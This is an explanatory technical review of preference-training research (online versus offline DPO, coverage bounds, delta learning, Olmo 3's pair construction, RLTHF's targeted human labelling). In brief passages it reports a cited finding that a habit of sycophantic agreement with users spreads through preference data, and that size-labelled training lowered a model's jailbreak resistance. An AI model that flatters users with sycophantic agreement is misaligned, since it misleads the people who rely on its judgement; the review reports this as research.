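Tang and colleagues tested whether their result could be explained by the wider variety of answers in online training. They saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. The shuffling changed only the order of the data, and without it the training would have repeated the online run exactly. On most of the datasets, the new policy did hardly better than one from ordinary offline training.

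The four-answer example suggests why the order matters. Early in an online run, the policy trains on comparisons between answers it often gives at that point, and later on comparisons between better answers that have become common. After shuffling, it may train early on answers from the end of the run, which it would almost never write at that stage. A little shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the team shuffled more.

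Another possibility was that the offline answers were too poor. To test this, the team had the final online policy write both answers in every pair and the gold model label them. Although these answers were very good, a new policy trained offline on the pairs improved only slightly on its starting point.

The offline policies wrote worse answers than the online policies, even though they were better at predicting the labels. We can treat a policy as a classifier by checking which answer in a pair has the higher $h$. Offline policies picked the gold model's choice in 60–70% of the original pairs, and online policies in slightly less than half. Online training doesn't require a policy to classify a fixed set of pairs, because the answers it trains on change as the policy changes.

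Replacing IPO with plain imitation of the winning answer left a gap on most of the datasets, as did increasing the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling itself matters, but in their results the variety of answers could explain more of the advantage than that conclusion suggests. On the Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled pairs worked almost as well as online training. With plain imitation, the shuffled pairs worked about as well on the other datasets too. On two of the three tasks in the scaling test, the disadvantage of shuffled pairs shrank as the policies grew. Today's models are much larger than 11 billion parameters, so the order of the pairs may matter less for them.

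In a last test, Tang and colleagues varied the source of the two answers. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from a policy 800 steps into online training worked better than pairs from two later policies. This fits Tülu 3's ablation, in which having the SFT model write one answer per pair helped, though delta learning later got good results from pairs written entirely by other models. The original datasets were also hard to beat, but the team had fine-tuned the starting model on both answers in every pair, so these "offline" answers were in effect already close to its own.

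### Coverage

Song and colleagues use the word *coverage* for something more exact than variety. A reference model covers a policy if it gives every answer that policy might give, and not too much more rarely. The measure is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$\max_{y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

*Global* coverage means that one number $C$ works for all possible policies. In the four-answer example, a policy could give D every time, so $C$ has to be at least $1/0.003\approx 333$. If there were a fifth answer with a reference probability of zero, no finite $C$ would be large enough.

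Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, even a policy that fits the labels almost perfectly can drift to answers the reference model never gives, as in Zeng and colleagues' toy case. RLHF needs only *local* coverage, for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. The reason is short. Suppose that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The policy can then gain at most $2R$ in average reward over the reference model, which pays no KL penalty. The best policy can't do worse than the reference model overall, so its penalty can't exceed that gain:

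$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le 2R$$

With scores between $-1$ and $1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 20. In both cases, the final policy's possible shortfall grows with $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learned reward's average squared error on the reference model's answers. But RLHF can use the smaller, local $C$.

These proofs concern the worst case. They show that DPO can fail where RLHF can't, but not how often it will fail with real models. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a 10% chance, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, so the global $C$ is enormous and the guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful. Song and colleagues point out that even the local $C$ can be very large.

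The theorems also assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs, so DPO can fail in this way even on data that was on-policy when training began. Sampling from the policy during training protects RLHF from this failure because it reveals when the policy starts to give strange answers.

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses fresh samples from the current policy without labeling them. It runs DPO on a fixed dataset and uses the samples only to measure and penalize the policy's KL divergence. On summaries, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback, HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and DPO scored 28.4%. Some of the benefit of fresh samples therefore comes without anybody judging them, but not all of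 it, since HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below PPO's.

The gain also varies between models. When Li and Khashabi repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback, HyPO raised the AlpacaEval score of Tülu 3's 8B SFT model from 14.2% to 18.1% but made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Pushing down bad answers

DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer, so other answers must become more likely. But in all of Tang and colleagues' runs, the winning answers in the original dataset also became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs. The policy learned to tell winning answers from losing ones because the probability of the losing answers fell further.

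Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that whether preference training makes the chosen answers more likely depends on the model and the data. When they trained a small Pythia model on pairs of its own answers, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely, but when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen answers became more likely. They think the results differed because Mistral 7B had more capacity and the two answers in UltraFeedback's pairs were less alike.

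When both answers in a pair become less likely, answers outside the dataset become more likely. If the model has learned a general lesson, as in Song and colleagues' example, those answers may be better than anything in the dataset, but they may also be worse. Offline training doesn't show which, because nobody evaluates them. In online training, they appear in the next batch, and the judge can reject the bad ones.

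Lowering the probability of bad answers still helps. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO raised the average reward on UltraFeedback by much more than imitating the chosen answers alone. In controlled tasks, they also combined DPO with on-policy sampling, where the current policy wrote new pairs and a reward model labeled them. On tasks where the policy had to change a lot, this online DPO learned faster and ended up better than offline DPO, PPO or on-policy imitation.

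### How far the policy has to move

Tajwar and colleagues designed those tasks so that they knew which answers were best. One task rewarded the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely gave. Another rewarded answers close to the average length in the data, which the model often gave. A third also rewarded short answers but used a reward model trained on data in which 95% of the answers had been cut short, so the data differed considerably from the policy's own answers.

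They then varied how old the answers were. Each PPO update used 64 answers, but the policy generated between 64 and 256 at once. With 64, every update used answers from the current policy, while with 256, the last of four updates used answers from a policy three updates old.

Fresher answers led to faster progress and higher rewards on both tasks that favoured short answers, but made hardly any difference when answers of average length were best. Other training methods gave similar results, though some runs were unstable. Fresher answers also helped on AlpacaFarm's data with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

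A policy that writes long answers almost never writes a very short one, so it can't learn directly that very short is best, only that its shorter answers beat its longer ones. After an update its answers are a little shorter, and comparing these new answers shortens them further. Old answers slow this down because their lengths are all ones the policy has already moved away from. If the policy already gives the best answers regularly, as when average length is best, it doesn't need to move and stale data is good enough.

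It is surprising that delays of only one to three updates mattered at all. Methods that correct for the mismatch tolerate much more of it. In the same study, PPO, which limits the influence of outdated samples, could train on each batch eight times without doing worse. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with a second pass over the batch, but too many passes made the results worse.

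### Mathematics, code and open-ended requests

In these experiments, the offline answers came either from the starting model or from datasets whose answers were not much better than its own. Developers who use public data can usually take answers from models stronger than their own instead. Li and Khashabi tested this with UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs used two of the dataset's existing answers per prompt, and the on-policy pairs used new answers from the starting model. The same reward model labelled both sets, and DPO trained on the same number of pairs from each. The model wrote all its answers before training, so this tests the effect of who writes the answers, not the effect of online training.

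Neither source was better overall:

| Starting model and prompts | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

These are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The overall results were nearly tied, but they differed by kind of request. For Llama, on-policy pairs were 5.7 points better on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Off-policy pairs were 2.9 points better on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Longer answers didn't explain the pattern.

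The split is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A model tends to make its own kinds of mistakes in mathematics, and pairing its wrong solution with its own correct one targets those mistakes. A request for a story or a recommendation has many good answers, and other models may write kinds that the model would never try. However, AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so each category is small, and the differences on open-ended requests could be chance. A language model also judged the mathematics and code, so a higher win rate there doesn't necessarily mean more correct solutions.

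The mixture's advantage is more convincing because it appeared with both models and both sets of prompts. The mixture also raised the average score on eight other benchmarks in all four combinations. Mixing in equal shares worked better than the other proportions Li and Khashabi tried.

They also tested whether the other models' answers helped only by adding variety. They made Llama's own answers more varied, either by raising the sampling temperature or by asking it for a different answer each time. Raising the temperature lowered its AlpacaEval score slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2% at the highest setting, and asking for different answers gave a score of 21.4%. The reward model also rated the varied answers lower. UltraFeedback's answers add variety without lowering quality, because some come from models such as GPT-4 that write better than Llama. Dropping the worst 60% of UltraFeedback before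 mixing helped further.

### An early stage and a late stage

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source depends on the model as well. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds. In each round the pairs held either UltraFeedback's answers or new ones from the model as it then was, and a small preference model called PairRM labelled both kinds. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

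| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own answers | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own answers | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own answers | Own answers | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

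Llama learned much more from its own answers in every case. Zephyr did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and its own answers second, and reversing the order lowered its score by 11 points. Phi-2 barely changed, and most of its differences could be due to chance.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the early stage, which they call *preference injection*, the model hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and needs diverse answers to learn them. In the later stage, *preference fine-tuning*, it needs high-quality answers. On this account, Llama was in the later stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the early one, and Zephyr moved from one to the other during its first round on UltraFeedback.

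To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third kind of pair, with both answers from Llama 3 8B. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr, like UltraFeedback's, but better and less diverse. In the first round, the Llama pairs added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback.

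Most of the second-round benefit therefore didn't depend on Zephyr writing the answers. Without the adjustment for length, Llama's answers did just as well as Zephyr's, with win rates of 37.0% and 36.9%. The role of diversity is less certain, because UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak one's, and a large difference in quality could help a model early in training as much as diversity does.

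#### Locating the boundary

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in before training it. For each prompt, they take two answers from the policy and two from the off-policy dataset. The preference model compares each policy answer with each dataset answer, giving four comparisons per prompt. If the dataset's answers win more than half of all comparisons, the model is in the early stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own answers.

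At the start, the policy's share of wins was 0.62 for Llama, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. (A caption in the paper defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits the numbers.) After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 0.66. With two further models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, there were 15 choices between the two sources, and by these scores the test picked the better source in 14.

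That record is less impressive than it looks, because all nine choices for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia favoured UltraFeedback, often by a point or less. The one failure came from Zephyr, the only model that changed stages. After a round on its own answers, its share was 0.58, so by the test it should have continued with them, but UltraFeedback added 8.5 points and its own answers 5.5. Sun and colleagues blame the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which lost to UltraFeedback's after adjusting for length. But the test itself compares quality, so this explanation implies that PairRM misjudged the answers. The test failed more badly when the team replaced DPO with SLiC. It favoured a second round on Llama's own answers, and Llama's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

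The test measures whether the judge prefers the policy's own answers or those of other models. It doesn't measure diversity or how well the model has learned the judge's preferences. The results mostly fit a simpler rule, which is to train on other models' answers while they are better than the policy's own, then switch to the policy's.

#### How well the stages explain the conflicting results

The simpler rule helps explain one apparent contradiction. Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh on-policy answers matter most when the policy is far from the best answers, whereas Sun and colleagues found that weak models, which are furthest from the best answers, do better with off-policy data. But the two studies compared on-policy data with different alternatives. Tajwar and colleagues' stale answers came from slightly older versions of the same policy, so the policy could learn nothing from them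 that it couldn't learn from fresh ones. Sun and colleagues' off-policy data, UltraFeedback, includes answers from GPT-4 that Zephyr could hardly have written.

Tang and colleagues' results fit less well. Training on very good answers from a finished online policy did little for their starting model. The stages can account for this, because an early model is supposed to need diverse answers and these all came from one policy, but the simpler rule can't. Neither explains why the order of the pairs matters so much when the answers are the same.

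The results for the two Llama models are the hardest to reconcile. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at almost the same score on AlpacaEval 2.0 (24.6% and 24.4%), and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback raised both by similar amounts (to 27.7% and 27.9%). A round on its own answers then took Llama 3 to 34.0%, but Llama 3.1 only to 27.3%. If Llama 3 was already in the later stage, Llama 3.1 should have been too. The studies used different reward models and training settings as well as different versions of Llama. Because the boundary test depends on the judge, it might have placed Llama 3.1 in the early stage if run with Li and Khashabi's reward model, but nobody has tried this.

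## Delta learning and Olmo 3: useful pairs written entirely by other models

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can gain a good deal from comparing two answers that are both worse than what it would write. This would contradict the view that other models' answers help only while they are better than the policy's own. They call the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer the *delta*. They hypothesize that for some pairs, imitating the chosen answer makes a model worse or at best leaves it unchanged, while preference training on the same pair teaches the model to write better answers than the chosen one.

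Their simplest example starts from Tülu 3's 8B SFT model, which scores 76.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B scores 44.4%. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the Tülu model on the 3B model's answers, its score fell. When they instead used DPO to train it to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's, its score rose to 81.5%.

The 3B model was only 0.3 points behind Tülu on this test, so its answers were hardly worse than Tülu's. A stricter comparison used two Qwen 2.5 models. The 1.5B model scores 66.2% and the 0.5B model 39.2%, yet DPO on their answers raised Tülu's score to 79.8%.

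### Why worse answers can help

In an artificial experiment on what a model learns from such pairs, Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to include bolded sections in its answers. It wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. They then trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
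| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards answers with three sections. DPO taught it that more sections are better, and because no pair contained an answer with too many, the model kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. Reward models that have learned to score long answers higher fail in the same way. The pairs don't show the model where to stop, so the developer has to end training before it goes too far.

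### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. Its true class depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls, and the vector $\theta^*$ is perpendicular to that boundary. A model is also a vector, and its error rate is its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by 180°. A model with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° from $\theta^*$, and turning it towards $\theta^*$ improves it.

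Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input with 0 or 1. The student learns to prefer the label $y_c$ from the better teacher to the label $y_r$ from the worse one. On a single input, training moves the student by a small multiple of

$$(y_c-y_r)\,x$$

This is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction of $\theta_c-\theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are each scaled to length one.

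Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The component of the movement along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are.

The rest of the movement is sideways and comes from the teachers' mistakes. Training at first improves the student if

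$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle s_0,\,s_\Delta\rangle$$

where $s_0$ is the sideways part of the student, scaled to length one, and $s_\Delta$ is the sideways part of the difference between the teachers. The right-hand side is large only when the movement adds to mistakes the student already makes. With many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so for most pairs of teachers the right-hand side is near zero and the condition holds.

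Geng and colleagues consider a student with 80% accuracy and two teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student, though the improvement may be tiny. If all three models make unrelated mistakes, the student can reach only about 80.2%, and too much training lowers its accuracy towards 57%. If the two teachers err in the same direction, their mistakes largely cancel and the student can reach about 87%. That would favour taking both teachers from one model family.

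The proof assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, that the teachers' mistakes are random relative to the student's, and that training uses a simpler loss than DPO's. Language models learn from much the same text, so a student may well share its teachers' mistakes. The proof shows how two weak teachers can help a stronger student, but experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

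### Labelling pairs by model size

For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT model and about 265,000 of its prompts, but replaced its large pool of models and its GPT-4o judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Because the labels depend only on which model is larger, no person or AI judge compares the answers. Geng and colleagues estimate that Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. Generating the new answers took about 6% of the original computation.

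| Model | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected answers) | 66.2 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen answers) | 77.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 76.0 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Tülu after DPO on the Qwen pairs | 83.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu after DPO on Tülu 3's own data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

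The 0.4-point lead is best read as a tie, because Geng and colleagues followed Tülu 3's practice of reporting the best of five random seeds. A tie is still remarkable given how little the recipe costs. The recipe also matched the judged data on OLMo 2 7B, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

The claim that Tülu learned from weaker answers is only partly true here. Qwen 2.5 3B has a slightly higher average than Tülu's SFT model and twice its score on MATH, so in mathematics Tülu may simply have learned from a better model. IFEval is stronger evidence for the claim, because the Qwen model scores seven points below Tülu on it and Tülu still gained seven points.

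Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the same Qwen answers. Its labels matched the size labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size labels. Only the labels differed, so using an expensive judge brought no benefit on average for these answers.

Model size is a poor preference label for skills that don't improve with size. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%, so on such prompts the size label tends to favour the less safe answer. After training on these pairs, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, lower than the 79.1% it had after training on Tülu 3's data. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not correct this bias.

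The accuracy of size labels also varies by task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared these labels with known correct answers. The labels were right on 84.5–89.1% of pairs for agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, but only 66.3–66.8% for reasoning. These figures cover the roughly one in five pairs where exact matching could distinguish the two answers. In most other pairs, both answers were wrong.

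### How large the gap has to be

The seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, make 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on each pair and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's original data followed the same trend.

Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. DPO made both answers in these pairs less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect this does the most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

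The quality of the chosen answers mattered up to roughly Tülu's own level and made little difference beyond it. DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones beat SFT on the 72B model's answers. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, had found that imitating a strong teacher did at least as well as AI feedback. The results may differ because Tülu's SFT model had already learned from GPT-4o's answers and had little left to gain from imitation.

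### Olmo 3's reasoning models

Ai2 ran into the same limit on imitation when it built Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairing answers from Qwen3 32B, as chosen, with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, as rejected, for 200,000 prompts. Ai2 labeled the answers by model size partly because few open models publish their reasoning, so it couldn't assemble a varied pool of models like Tülu 3's.

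A development version of the 7B model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT, on Qwen3 32B's answers, lowered the average to 64.5. The team thinks this failed because Olmo had already been trained on better data than these answers. DPO on the pairs, starting from the same development model, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, averaged 83.2, so it was much stronger than the student, unlike the model that wrote the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' small-model experiments.

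The gains were mostly in mathematics and code. The score rose from 58.8 to 66.3 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and rose from 67.0 to 72.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2, and general knowledge scores fell slightly. DPO also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, so the model had not merely become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

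### When all the answers are good

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, Ai2 first tried to update the judged pipeline it had used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, with newer models writing the answers and GPT-4.1 judging them. The resulting data was no better than the old OLMo 2 data. Most of the new models were so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in quality.

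The team then deliberately made the rejected answers worse. It included weak models' answers for every prompt and rejected the lowest-scoring answer, whereas Tülu 3 had rejected a random answer that scored below the chosen one. Finally, the team combined these judged pairs with pairs labelled by model size, again from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B.

| DPO data | MATH | BigBenchHard | IFEval | Average of 9 tests |
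|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (development 7B SFT model) | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 51.9 |
| Old OLMo 2 pairs | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Newer models and judge | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 55.4 |
| The same, always with weak models | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 56.3 |
| The same, rejecting the worst answer | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 57.6 |
| Size-labelled and judged pairs | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 60.4 |

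Size-labelled pairs were better for mathematics, while judged pairs were better for following precise instructions. Combining them beat the size-labelled pairs alone by 2.8 points, but much of that lead came from BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Without that test, the lead was 1.0 point.

Pairs labelled by model size still favoured long answers, even without a judge, because Qwen3 32B usually writes more than Qwen3 0.6B. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer, compared with at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs. Ai2 therefore kept chat pairs only if the two answers differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores after DPO, but the resulting model, which wrote shorter answers, performed better after reinforcement learning.

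Scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME were still rising at that point.

### When the label gives away the writer

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the student can fit the labels by learning to recognise the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this shortcut is. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only that habit, and guesses when it doesn't separate the two answers, can pick the chosen one with accuracy

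$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to label the pair correctly 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure. With a pool of models, the same model can write the chosen answer for one prompt and the rejected answer for another, which weakens the link between style and label.

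Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of a judged OLMo 2 dataset and replaced its answers with answers from single pairs of models. The judged data raised the average score of OLMo 2 1B by 4.80 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 on average. Six other students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did worse on single-pair data than on judged data. During training, the students matched the single-pair labels much more accurately than the judged ones, which is consistent with their having learned a shortcut. On GSM8K problems, a classifier that used only formatting perfectly separated the answers of one pair of models.

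These results are hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' tie on OLMo 2 7B. A small gap between the paired models can't fully explain the difference, because Curci and colleagues also tried Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the two models Ai2 used. Their students were mostly smaller or older, and many of the answers were far better than the students could write. This may have caused the same harm that Geng and colleagues saw with Qwen 72B over 32B. The judged dataset also differed from the single pairs in both which models wrote the answers and how the answers were labelled. To separate these effects, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and labelled them by the models' benchmark rank, without a judge. Three of four students improved more than with single pairs, but all four scored well below what they achieved with the judged data.

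Two other papers raise doubts about what the delta teaches. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs of mathematical answers from a 4B model. Every combination of right and wrong answers helped, even when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Scores rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0%, a range so narrow that correctness can't have been the main thing the model learned. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a habit of agreeing with users can spread through preference data on neutral subjects, and its tests include delta-learning pairs.

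### Adding the model's own answers

Tülu gained 6.2 points from training on pairs written entirely by other models, so on-policy answers aren't necessary for a large improvement. Comparisons between answers a policy is unlikely to give can improve it more than the argument for on-policy data implied.

Geng and colleagues didn't test whether Tülu would have gained more from its own answers. In their closest experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen answers and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In a separate experiment, they trained the same 8B model on UltraFeedback pairs, excluding answers from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and its average rose to 64.5. The model's own answers brought no visible advantage, but the two experiments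 also used different prompts and labels, and a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

Olmo 3's later training gives some reason to expect that on-policy data would improve results further. After DPO, Ai2 used reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained writes answers and programs or an AI judge score them. In a test on the 7B Think model, SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7, SFT with reinforcement learning 71.9, and all three together 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run. Reinforcement learning also gave the model new information, such as whether a solution was correct, so the extra 1.4 points after DPO can't be attributed to the use of its own answers alone.

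## Skywork-Reward-V2 and RLTHF: where a limited number of human labels helps most

If the rule of thumb about noise and bias is right, human labels should help most on the pairs that the AI judge gets wrong. Lee and colleagues' trial of mixed labels didn't test this, but two 2025 projects, Skywork-Reward-V2 and RLTHF, chose which pairs people should label. Both took existing public pairs and changed only the labels, so their results are evidence about who should label the answers, not who should write them.

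How much a human label is worth depends on where it goes. Suppose that in some group of pairs the AI judge is right with probability $q_{\text{AI}}$ and a person with probability $q_{\text{person}}$. Each pair that a person relabels then adds, on average,

$$q_{\text{person}}-q_{\text{AI}}$$

correct labels. If the judge is right on 75% of all pairs and people never err, four random pairs need relabelling to fix one mistake. In a group where the judge is right only 30% of the time, the same four labels fix almost three. But people do err, especially on close pairs, and where they are no better than the judge their labels add nothing.

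### How RLTHF finds the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method developed at Microsoft, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works in rounds:

1. An AI judge, usually GPT-4o, labels every pair from a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from the reward of the chosen one, and ranks all the pairs by this *reward gap*.
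4. The developer reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking automatically, and people relabel the pairs just above them.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, ranks the pairs again, and returns to step 4.

A reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, so its scores can contradict some of the labels it learned from. If GPT-4o labels the polite email as better in 90 pairs and the rude one as better in 10 similar pairs, the reward model learns to score polite emails higher. In those 10 pairs, the email GPT-4o chose then scores lower than the one it rejected, so the gap is negative and the label is probably a mistake.

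When the gaps are plotted from highest to lowest, the curve falls steeply, flattens, and falls steeply again. The method uses the two bends as boundaries. If the upper bend is at a gap of 2, the method treats a gap below −2 as equally strong evidence against the label and reverses it without human review. Human labeling starts at −2, where the reward model is less sure.

This ranking doesn't catch consistent errors, because the reward model learns them and places the affected pairs near the top with the trustworthy ones. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having the user check a small sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. That check would reveal a judge that has badly misunderstood the task, but probably not a bias that affects one pair in twenty.

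The team tested the method on two datasets that Google had also used: HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (161,000 pairs), and TL;DR, OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries (93,000 pairs). They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and selected 4% of that quarter for human labelling in each round. They took these labels from the original dataset instead of hiring annotators.

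### What the targeted labels achieved

With human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF (roughly 9,700 labels), the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of TL;DR (roughly 6,500 labels), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. At $1 per label, the minimum Lambert gives, a developer would pay about $10,000 for the HH-RLHF labels instead of $161,000 for the whole dataset.

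Most of the gain came from choosing which pairs humans labelled. Per human label, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy on HH-RLHF as labelling random pairs did, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The gain is also too large to come from the relabelled pairs alone, since relabelling 6% of the pairs can correct at most 6% of the labels. The reward model must have applied what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs. Collecting the labels over several rounds rather than all at once also helped, by up to 4.2 points.

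Two details of the training turned out to be essential. The team put four copies of each human label into the training data, and it left out AI labels from the doubtful middle of the ranking. The accuracies below are from a test that started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini:

| After five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
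| Human labels, without the copies and the filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the method did not improve, because the AI labels were its only information about what people prefer. More surprisingly, human labels covered a fifth of the pairs in the quarter by the third row, yet accuracy had still hardly moved because the remaining wrong AI labels outweighed them. This may be one reason why simply mixing human and AI labels achieved so little at Google.

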